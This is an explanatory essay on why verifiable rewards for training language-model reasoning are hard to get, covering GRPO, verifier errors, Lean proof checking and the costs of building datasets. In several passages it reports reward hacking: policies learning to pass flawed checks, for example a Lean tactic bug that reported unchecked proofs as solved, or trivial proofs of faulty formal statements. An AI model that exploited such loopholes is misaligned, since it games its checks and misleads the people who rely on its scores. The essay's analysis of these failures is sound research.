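# Why verifiable rewards for language-model reasoning are hard to obtain

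## What a verifiable reward is and what a training environment must supply

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and a training update makes attempts like those that passed more likely. The verifiable reward is the score from the check, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. RLVR saves the considerable work of writing solutions for the model to imitate, but someone still has to supply the problems and a trustworthy way to check the answers.

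*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its name. At the time, researchers commonly scored a language model's outputs with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Lambert and colleagues replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics, and half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test. The gains were small. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set.

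Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a much larger effect. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) started from a base model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the designers wanted to measure.

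### One training step

In each training step, the policy (the model in training) receives a set of prompts, each the text of one problem, and writes several complete attempts, or rollouts, for each prompt. The rollouts differ because the policy samples its words partly at random. A verifier, or checker, then decides which rollouts earn the reward. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems per step and ran 10,400 steps, producing about 5.3 million rollouts, far too many for people to mark.

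In mathematics, the usual check is to compare the policy's final answer with an answer key, the stored correct answer. The prompt specifies a fixed place for the final answer, such as a box, so that the verifier can extract it. The comparison takes some care because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. *DAPO* (2025) avoids this problem by changing the questions. Where an answer had the form (a+√b)/c, a language model rewrote the problem to ask for a+b+c, and all 17,000 problems in the finished set have integer answers.

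For code, the verifier usually runs the submitted program on a test suite, a set of inputs with expected outputs, and typically gives the reward only if every output matches. Neither check evaluates the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right number through two cancelling mistakes scores 1, the same as a sound one.

A widely used rule for turning these marks into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older algorithm that Lambert and colleagues used, PPO, needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

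A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in that rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets the strength of the push. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy.

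Suppose two of eight rollouts on a problem pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing rollout gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The total upward push from the two passes equals the total downward push from the six failures.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general form. If a share p of the rollouts pass, each pass gets +√((1−p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1−p)). A pass therefore counts for more when passes are rare. If one rollout in eight passes, it gets +2.65, but if seven in eight pass, each gets +0.38.

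### Problems that are too easy or too hard

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight pass, because every reward again equals the mean. In both cases, the policy learns nothing from the rewards, despite the computation used to generate the rollouts.

How often this happens depends on the policy's chance p of solving the problem. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (*Goldilocks RL*, 2026) give the probability that a group of G rollouts has no signal as p^G + (1−p)^G. With eight rollouts, that probability is under 1% when the policy solves the problem 50% of the time, about 10% at a 25% success rate, 66% at 5%, and 92% at 1%. They also show that an upper bound on the size of the update is proportional to √(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. They offer this as a simplified intuition, not a full account of training,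 but the bound agrees with the arithmetic above.

The waste is large in practice. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times. For 51.4% of the problems, the attempts were either all right or all wrong. The proportion also changes during training. In the *DAPO* runs, the number of problems that the policy always solved kept rising, so a fixed set gradually supplied fewer useful problems. *DAPO* therefore generates extra groups and discards those with uniform results. Adding this step to a recipe that already contained the team's other changes raised the AIME score from 42 to 50, although the discarded rollouts still used computation.

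"Learned nothing" needs qualifying when training includes the penalty for drift, because the penalty can still change the policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 190 MATH problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the researchers trained on those problems alone, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update, pulling the policy back towards the reference model.

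A correct check thus does nothing by itself to train a policy that never solves the problem. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) showed this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* with a route-finding puzzle. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. The model never found the path, and training left its success rate at zero. Three more elaborate methods, built to reward intermediate steps or encourage varied attempts, did no better.

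Then they mixed in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, and the policy eventually solved the large ones with the same plain training. The choice of easier problem mattered. The policy learned to try two branches and stop when the smaller graphs had two branches of five nodes, and to look the answer up directly when they had five branches of two nodes. Neither habit helped on the large graphs. This is one small model on one artificial task, so the result is weak evidence about which easier problems work elsewhere. But the stall follows from the formula and should appear with any model given hard enough problems.

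### What a wrong mark does to the update

Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish two kinds of verifier error in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on the subject. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Both definitions depend on what the designer intended to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. Most work on RLVR aims only for a correct final answer.

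The table returns to the eight rollouts, of which two are really correct.

| Verifier's marks | Passes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All marks right | 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One false positive | 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One false negative | 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The false positive moves the accepted wrong answer from −0.58 to +1.29 and lowers each of the two correct answers from +1.73 to the same value. The update now reinforces all three equally, so a third of the positive reinforcement in the group goes to the wrong answer.

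With the false negative, the rejected correct answer drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and the update discourages it along with the six wrong ones. The other correct answer rises to +2.65. The policy still moves towards a correct solution, but if the two correct rollouts used different methods, it moves towards the accepted method and away from the rejected one.

Both errors do more damage on harder problems. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier marks them correctly, the policy learns nothing from the group, which is wasteful but harmless. A single false positive in that group gives a wrong answer an advantage of +2.65, with no correct answer to offset it. If only one of the eight is correct, a single false negative removes the group's entire training signal. This is a problem because a policy needs more hard problems as it improves.

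Mroueh also proved, under idealised conditions, that GRPO raises the policy's success rate above the reference model's, where success means only that the verifier accepted the answer. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. An isolated error among hundreds of groups probably has little effect, but measurements are needed to show whether real errors are isolated and how common they are.

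### Three requirements and a two-part claim

Researchers use "environment" to mean a source of problems together with a check that scores the answers. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) define it more strictly in *RLVE*, as a prompt template, a program that generates problems to fill it, and a verifier. In their simplest example, the policy must sort a list of numbers. The generator draws a random list, a sorting program computes the answer, and longer lists make harder problems. A fixed collection of competition questions with an answer key, the kind of environment most early work used, has no generator and so fits only the broader definition.

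What a good environment must offer is the subject of Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Structured In-Context Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They set three requirements:

- **Scalability:** an automated process can build large numbers of high-quality environments from existing data at low cost.
- **Generalizable reasoning:** what the policy learns in the environment carries over to other kinds of reasoning.
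- **Verifiability:** clear, objective rules settle whether an answer is correct.

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests that the list should also include difficulty suited to the policy. Zeng and colleagues treat achieving this match as one of two obstacles to scaling up this kind of training, along with the expense of collecting problems with known answers.

Yu and colleagues then claim that existing environments fall short in two ways. Mathematics and coding environments scale poorly because they rely heavily on expert annotation. A language model absorbs the rules of mathematics during its initial training on text, but in their account people must still do the expensive work of building the problem sets. Game environments have explicit rules in the game engine, but they argue that the skills a policy learns there are too specialised to support generalizable reasoning.

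The claim is plausible and widely shared in some form, but Yu and colleagues take it as a premise, citing two papers for each half. Their main experiments compare their own method, which builds environments from databases of linked facts, with prompting, imitation of worked solutions, and reinforcement learning without the database. None of these comparisons involves training a model on a mathematics dataset, a coding dataset or a game. Coding is also hard to classify under the scheme, because an interpreter runs a program by explicit rules, much as a game engine does, and any expert labour goes into the problems and the tests.

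The two halves can fail separately, and the evidence for each is different. For mathematics and code, the following sections start with theory on when an answer is easier to check than to find, then cover who built the existing sets and what they cost. They then use audits of answer checkers and test suites to assess how reliable those checks are, and training runs with deliberately faulty rewards to assess how much the errors matter. For games, the evidence comes from transfer experiments, which train a model on games or puzzles and test it on something else. The final topic is trials of the proposed replacements: generated environments, checks added to existing material, and rewards that need no exact check.

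## Theory: why some answers are cheap to check and others are not

Automatic checking is useful only if it takes much less work than solving the problem or marking each answer by hand. For some problems, turning the rules into a check takes almost no extra work.

### Problems that come with their own check

A program can check a finished Sudoku grid without a stored solution. It confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the grid keeps the digits given in the puzzle. Puzzles are also easy to make. Zeng and colleagues start from a random complete grid and blank out some cells. A puzzle made this way may have several solutions. A checker that applies the rules accepts any of them, while an answer key with only one solution would wrongly reject the others. Solving a puzzle can take a long search, and as the grid gets larger, the worst cases quickly become impractical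 for every known method.

The problem of finding a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, illustrates the gap between finding an answer and checking it. Twenty points can be put in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but every known one takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed route only requires confirming that all 20 points appear once and that the network contains the 19 links between consecutive points. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian path is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

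This advantage applies only to "yes" answers. A listed route proves that a route exists, but nobody knows of a comparably short way to prove that a network has none. A problem generator can avoid this difficulty by choosing a random route first and then adding other links. NP-completeness also describes the worst cases, and many random networks are easy, so choosing an NP-complete problem does not guarantee that the training problems will be hard.

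For antiderivatives, the generator starts with the answer, because differentiation follows fixed rules while integration is much harder. Some ordinary-looking functions, such as e^(−x²), have no antiderivative made of standard functions. The generator picks, say, f(x) = x² sin x, differentiates it to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, and gives the policy that derivative to integrate. Since x² sin x + 5 is equally correct, a careful verifier differentiates the policy's answer and compares the result with the original derivative, so the environment never computes an integral. The drawback is that the policy gets only integrals whose answers the generator could write down.

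In all these cases a programmer states the rules once, and they apply to every problem the generator produces.

### Where checking is no easier

Many tasks that people want reasoning models to do have no such rule, or have one that a program cannot apply. For example, there is no agreed test of whether an essay is persuasive. Gupta and Joshi note that training in medicine, science and open-ended writing relies on rubrics (lists of marking criteria) and on language models as judges, so both the criteria and the judges' verdicts can be wrong.

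A mathematical proof in ordinary prose can be judged by whether each step follows from the earlier ones. But mathematicians leave out steps they expect readers to supply, and reconstructing those can take an expert a long time. Even the person who wrote the proof may be unsure it is correct. Lean (2026), a set of slides about the proof-checking language of that name, reports that the mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one theorem. He still had small doubts about it, and in 2020 he challenged others to formalize it, which means rewriting it so a computer can check it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" across mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result.

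Programs are hard to check because a correct program must give the right output on every input, and there can be too many inputs to test. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer that tested a billion per second would need nearly 600 years. Analyzing the code cannot always replace testing, because Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes the required function.

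RLVR avoids both difficulties through easier checks, testing the final answer instead of the proof and a sample of inputs instead of all of them.

### The final answer as a proxy

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but crossing out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. A verifier that compares final answers rewards this method on the first problem and penalises it on the second. The main defence of such verifiers is that a bad method is unlikely to keep giving right answers over a varied set of problems.

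The defence is weaker when answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of passing. On a yes-or-no question the chance is one in two, and a group of eight blind guesses has a 99.6% chance of containing at least one pass. Such a group nearly always produces an update that has nothing to do with reasoning.

Checking final answers also restricts which problems can enter the training set. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that, for a triangle with sides a, b and c,

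a²b(a−b) + b²c(b−c) + c²a(c−a) ≥ 0,

and then asks when the two sides are equal. The only short answer here is the equality case, a = b = c, which anyone might guess from the form of the expression. Most of the difficulty lies in the proof, and a final-answer check ignores it. A designer who relies on such checks must drop the problem or keep only the easy part, and most research mathematics consists of proofs.

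### What passing tests can establish

Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. Suppose a bug appears on a fraction q of random inputs. The chance that n independent random tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q = 1%, a program with this bug would earn full reward from a ten-test suite with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. With 300 tests, that probability falls to 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05. Catching a bug with 95% probability takes about 3/q random tests, or three million if the bug appears on one input in a million.

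Real bugs are often harder to trigger than that, because programmers tend to get ordinary inputs right and make mistakes on special ones, such as an empty list or the largest number the machine can store. For example, a function might compute the absolute value of a 32-bit integer by flipping the sign of negative numbers. This works for every input except the most negative number, −2,147,483,648, which has no positive counterpart that fits in 32 bits. A million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of finding this bug, while someone who knows how computers store integers would find it with one test.

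So a strong test suite depends on someone's idea of where programs fail, and the number of tests is a poor measure of its quality. A language model can supply some of these ideas. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) had a model write generators of random and adversarial inputs for *VeriContest*, a collection of 1,006 competitive-programming problems. The resulting tests, about 246 per problem, together ran 99.6% of the lines in the reference programs, though a line that runs correctly on one value can still fail on another.

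Training makes gaps in a test suite matter more. The policy loses reward for bugs the suite catches, so the bugs that remain are the ones it misses.

### How a computer checks a proof

Unlike tests, a formal proof can establish a claim about every input, using a finite text that a program can check. The most popular system for writing formal proofs among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013.

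In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly as programmers speak of a number type or a text type, and a proof is an expression of that type. The manual of Rocq, a proof assistant of similar design, describes the kernel, which checks proofs, as a type checker that verifies that each expression has the type it should have.

A proof of the statement "if A and B, then B and A" is a small function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel works out the type of each piece and confirms that the result has the type "B and A". If the function returned the proofs in their original order, the kernel would find a proof of A where the statement requires a proof of B, and would reject the function. A proof about all whole numbers is likewise a function that turns any number n into a proof for that n, so one short expression can cover infinitely many cases.

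Hardly anyone writes long proofs in this raw form. People and language models use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. The Lean language reference explains that tactics can be complicated or even faulty without making proofs unreliable, because the kernel still checks the expression each one produces. This design meets the de Bruijn criterion described in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, since believing a proof requires trusting only a fairly small checker, not the search that found the proof.

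That is why no expert has to grade the proof. The verifier needs no answer key, since any valid proof will do, and a wrong step fails however persuasive it looks. Lean has over 270,000 formalized theorems by more than 750 contributors, and checking them is fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one recent kernel rechecks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

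The method also works for programs. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Lean* that an AI model translated the compression library zlib into Lean and that the translation passed zlib's test suite. The model then proved that decompressing the compressed data returns the original for any data under a gibibyte at every compression level, which no test suite could establish.

The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 it accepted an invalid proof because of a bug, which its developers fixed within days (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. Con-leche's creator, Breitner (2026), reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

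For training, a more likely problem is that the software around the kernel never sends it the proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives an example from older versions of Lean, in which a tactic called `apply?` could lead Lean to report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. At least three claimed solutions by the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to. But a policy in training can learn to use a loophole without looking for one, because the update reinforces any output that passes. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends its strictest checks for them.

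### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement matches the intended problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a two-line example. The Lean code states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all a, b, c and n in ℕ with n ≥ 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

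In training, this problem would only waste computation, since no rollout could pass. A statement that is too easy does more damage because it rewards a trivial proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an infinite word whose smallest repeating period is N. The Lean version expressed "smallest" as "no number below N is a period". But 0 is below N and counts as a period, because every word matches itself after a shift of 0. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a few lines could prove the Lean version without solving the hard olympiad problem.

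Such mistakes are not rare. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 released versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 statements in total. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof of the defect. Gupta and Joshi cite these totals as evidence that verifier error also affects formal proofs.

However, the totals are not an error rate. They count different versions of the same collection separately, and 208 of the 398 proven defects come from the ProverBench collection, mainly because it uses axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Many of the other findings are only warnings, for example that a statement doesn't rule out division by zero, which Lean evaluates as 0. FormalMath, the largest collection, provides a better estimate, with 141 proven defects in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40. The true rate may be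 higher, because these checkers detect mechanical faults but not failures to capture the original problem. For example, several versions of the miniF2F collection include the inequality from the 1983 triangle problem but omit the question about equality.

The team corrected 20 provably defective statements to see how the defects affected scores. Two theorem-proving models had solved none of the original statements. After the corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two.

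Language models can help find bad statements, but someone still has to sort through their warnings. In a trial on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Newer models probably do better. A suspiciously easy proof can also be a sign of a bad statement. When the AI system Aristotle solved problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it proved a weaker version than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until then. The instructions for AI auditors in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) encourage them to look for this kind of shortcut.

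Formal checks of programs have the same weakness. The zlib theorem guarantees that decompression restores the original data, but not that the compressed version is smaller. Xie and colleagues set two conditions for a specification, the formal description of what a program must do. Every correct program must satisfy it (soundness), and every program that satisfies it must be correct (completeness).

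Their specification for problem 34 on the practice site LeetCode failed the completeness condition. The program must return the first and last positions of a target number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the target is absent. The specification did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted outputs such as [−9, −8]. A program that returned such an output could have come with a valid proof that it met the specification. The team found the gap by turning specifications into programs and running them on deliberately wrong outputs. They found 60 incomplete specifications this way, about 6% of the collection, even though their process already included expert review. Like testing, this method relies on examples, so it can miss gaps.

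Writing specifications also seems harder to automate than writing code. The strongest model that Xie and colleagues tested produced correct code for 97.5% of the problems, but correct specifications for only 57.2%.

Compiling Lean code checks a proof, but someone still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that three have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But among 290 theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that all the code did, but a reader who saw only that it compiled could easily assume so.

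Reading the statement can be a lot of work. An AI system has now formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, in Lean. To understand the Lean version, one has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions.

Writing the formal proof has become much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model verify their own results. But a formal proof need not follow the argument in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the prose proof. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right, but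 if a designer wants the policy to write sound prose, the Lean check is again a proxy.

Formal proof moves the human work from grading answers to stating what counts as correct. How much work this saves depends on how many problems each statement covers. The rules of Sudoku cover every grid a generator can make. A theorem in Lean, or a specification for one LeetCode task, can be used to check any number of attempts at a single problem, so 10,000 such problems need 10,000 statements, and any of them can be wrong.

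## Construction records: who wrote the mathematics and coding sets, and at what cost

Building a problem set with automatic checks can involve writing the problems, supplying the answers, writing the checker or test suite, and reviewing the result. Yu and colleagues blame "expert annotation" for the poor scaling of mathematics and coding environments, but the term could mean any of these tasks. The builders of the best-known sets paid people for some of this work, reused material from exams, forums and software projects, and have recently used language models for some of it.

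### Problems written to order

OpenAI paid people to write GSM8K, the set of school word problems that Lambert and colleagues later used for training. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) report in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that freelancers hired through Upwork wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and that the data-labelling company Surge AI then helped bring the total to about 8,500. Workers re-solved every problem, but never ones they had written themselves, and the team fixed or dropped any problem whose answers disagreed. A further check on a smaller subset still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems.

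The problems take two to eight steps, mostly of basic arithmetic, so the writers did not need to be mathematicians. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student could solve all of them. Surge AI reports that it favoured people with mathematics or science degrees because they worked faster and made fewer mistakes. One writer had a mechanical engineering degree and was semi-retired after about 25 years in internet software, and another had left biochemistry research to raise her son.

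Much of the difficulty in writing the problems was wording them unambiguously. In one draft, Nathan adds half of the 14 blankets in his closet to his bed, and the question asks how much his blankets warm him. The answer depends on whether the bed already had a blanket. Surge AI had two people solve each problem to catch ambiguities like this.

The instructions also required every final answer to be a whole number, which makes checking trivial. The workers wrote out every solution step by step, but RLVR needs only the final number. Neither Cobbe and colleagues nor Surge AI reports the pay or the hours, so the cost of producing the final answers alone is unknown.

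The classic hand-written set for code is HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues built to test an early OpenAI coding model and describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It has 164 Python problems, each with a description, a reference solution and tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The team wrote new problems because the model had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, where more than ten collections already held solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

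So the effort behind HumanEval went into making its problems new, which matters more for a test than for training. HumanEval is also tiny for a training set. At DeepSeek's rate of 32 problems per step, a training run would get through it in just over five steps.

GSM8K and HumanEval are no longer good measures of leading models. Scale AI's *Math*, a page describing a replacement for GSM8K, says it is widely believed that GSM8K problems have leaked into training data. Scale AI had retired the replacement's leaderboard by January 2025. HumanEval was still commonly used to rank models when *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) surveyed the field, although a version with 80 times as many tests had shown that many scores were too high.

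### Contest problems and old code

Collecting existing problems is much cheaper than writing new ones. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, took 12,500 problems from American school competitions that go back decades. The contest writers had already invented problems with definite answers, so the remaining work was mostly formatting, such as putting every final answer in a box, writing probabilities as simplified fractions and listing which forms count as equal. MATH is now used for training as well as testing, and most researchers report results on only 500 of its problems.

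Those 500 problems are left over from a much more expensive project, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which set out to train a reward model that judges each step of a solution. Workers at Scale AI marked the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K, named after the roughly 800,000 that survived filtering. To get enough problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set, which left 500 for testing.

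To join the main phase, workers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, and they answered further control questions as they worked. The process cost too much for the team to repeat it to compare design choices. In smaller experiments, a large reward model provided the labels instead of humans.

The million labels collected for PRM800K are human judgements of the reasoning in solutions, a kind of supervision that RLVR does not use. Lightman and colleagues point out that rewarding final answers on MATH requires no human labelers, so PRM800K is not strong evidence that mathematics depends on expert annotation.

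Coding problems are also available ready-made. Chen and colleagues describe APPS, which draws partly on the programming-contest site Codeforces and has 10,000 problems with tests, about 60 times as many as HumanEval. SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from problem reports that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. Each report serves as the problem, the developers' fix as the reference answer, and the tests submitted with the fix as the checker.

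The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, however, not every possible one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers cleaned up the set. They reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, or about 55 reviews per developer. To qualify, they had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. A serious objection from any one reviewer was enough to remove a task, and 68.3% of tasks were removed. OpenAI kept 500 and admits that this rule probably removed some good ones.

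In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set. Faulty tests remained after the 2024 review, and leading models could recite some of the original fixes from memory. For the new review, at least six engineers examined each of 138 difficult tasks, twice as many people per task as in 2024.

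### What $138,000 bought

*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that building its training set of 103,000 mathematics problems took $138,000 in fees for OpenAI's GPT-4o model and 127,000 hours on Nvidia H20 chips. The construction process it describes has no paid annotators, which weakens these figures as evidence that mathematics sets are expensive.

The team began with 2.87 million existing questions, mainly from Math StackExchange, a forum where volunteers answer each other's questions. They then filtered them in four steps:

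1. A language model compared each question with the most similar problems in standard tests, and the team removed any that matched.
2. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each remaining question six times, and the team kept those with an average of at least 5 on a scale where the hardest problems in the set reach 9.
3. GPT-4o discarded questions without a checkable answer and rewrote chatty forum posts as precise questions.
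4. DeepSeek-R1 solved each question three times. The question stayed only if all three final answers matched each other and, where the source had one, the original answer.

The team kept about 95,000 questions, or 3.3% of the pool, and added 8,000 easier ones from another set. Most of the fees therefore went to screening questions that were discarded. Rating difficulty alone could have taken up to 17 million calls to GPT-4o. The chip time probably went to running the models that removed test problems and wrote solutions.

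Assuming an H20 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, the total is $265,000 to $392,000, or about $3 to $4 per finished problem. This leaves out the researchers' salaries and the unpaid work of the forum's users.

Zeng and colleagues cite DeepMath's cost as evidence that their own 400 environments cost far less to build, but the comparison leaves out the labour of building those environments by hand. At the same assumed chip prices, their environments cost less if each took under roughly $660 to $980 of expert labour, perhaps a day's work. Once the environments are built, generating further problems costs almost nothing.

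### How far the sets relied on experts

The table shows who did each kind of work.

| Set | Size | Problems | Answers | Checker or tests | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8,500 problems | Paid workers, some using drafts by GPT-3 | The same workers | Comparison of whole numbers | Other workers re-solved every problem |
| MATH | 12,500 problems | Contest authors | Solutions collected with the problems | Formatting and comparison rules from the researchers | Researchers standardised the format |
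| PRM800K | About 800,000 labels | Taken from MATH | Taken from MATH | Paid workers judged each step | Screening and control questions |
| HumanEval | 164 problems | Written by hand for the set | Written by hand | Hand-written tests | Other researchers later added tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | Problem reports on GitHub | Project developers' fixes | Tests submitted with the fixes | 93 developers, three per task |
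| DeepMath-103K | 103,000 problems | Mostly forum users, with rewriting by GPT-4o | Agreement among three DeepSeek-R1 solutions | Comparison by fixed rules | Language models filtered the pool |

Every set in the table took human skill to build, but Yu and colleagues' claim fits some sets much better than others. Of the three mathematics sets that supply problems and answers for RLVR, only GSM8K's builders had to commission them, and those problems are at school level. The need for paid experts is clearer for the coding sets, where people had to write tests for HumanEval and determine which of SWE-bench's existing tests were fair.

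Good mathematics problems that nobody has used yet are scarce. He and colleagues compared six popular training sets and found that most cover similar material, because their builders drew on the same contests. Tests also draw on these contests. Before cleaning, the pool of problems for DeepMath contained 90% of those in two common tests, the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC. New contests add few problems. The two AIME papers each year have 30 questions in total, fewer than DeepSeek used in a single training step.

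Forums are a larger source, and about 83,000 of DeepMath's problems appear in none of the other sets compared. But forums are also finite, and only about one question in 30 passed the filters.

Some mathematics problems can also be produced in large numbers. Alongside MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote 100 scripts, each generating about 50,000 exercises on a topic such as eigenvalues or conic sections. The scripts produced five million problems, 400 times as many as the researchers had collected from decades of contests. The exercises were meant to teach fundamentals, so they can't replace contest problems, but they show that the expense of writing problems depends more on the kind of problem than on the subject.

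### The market for environments

AI companies now also buy environments from specialist suppliers. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, counts more than 35 new companies that build them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at suppliers and AI developers. Many of these environments are copies of software, such as a travel site or a spreadsheet, in which a model must complete tasks. Each task has an automatic grader, such as a test suite or a language model applying a rubric.

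Several interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. One founder who quoted this range sells environments and benefits if customers think it is normal, but a researcher at a newer AI developer, which has reason to want low prices, confirmed it. That makes it the best figure available, though it rests on a few anonymous interviews. Two founders, both sellers, also said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

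The software itself costs extra. SemiAnalysis reports that suppliers hire overseas developers to build copies of websites, which cost about $20,000 each, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. If each copy supports 200 tasks, a website copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500.

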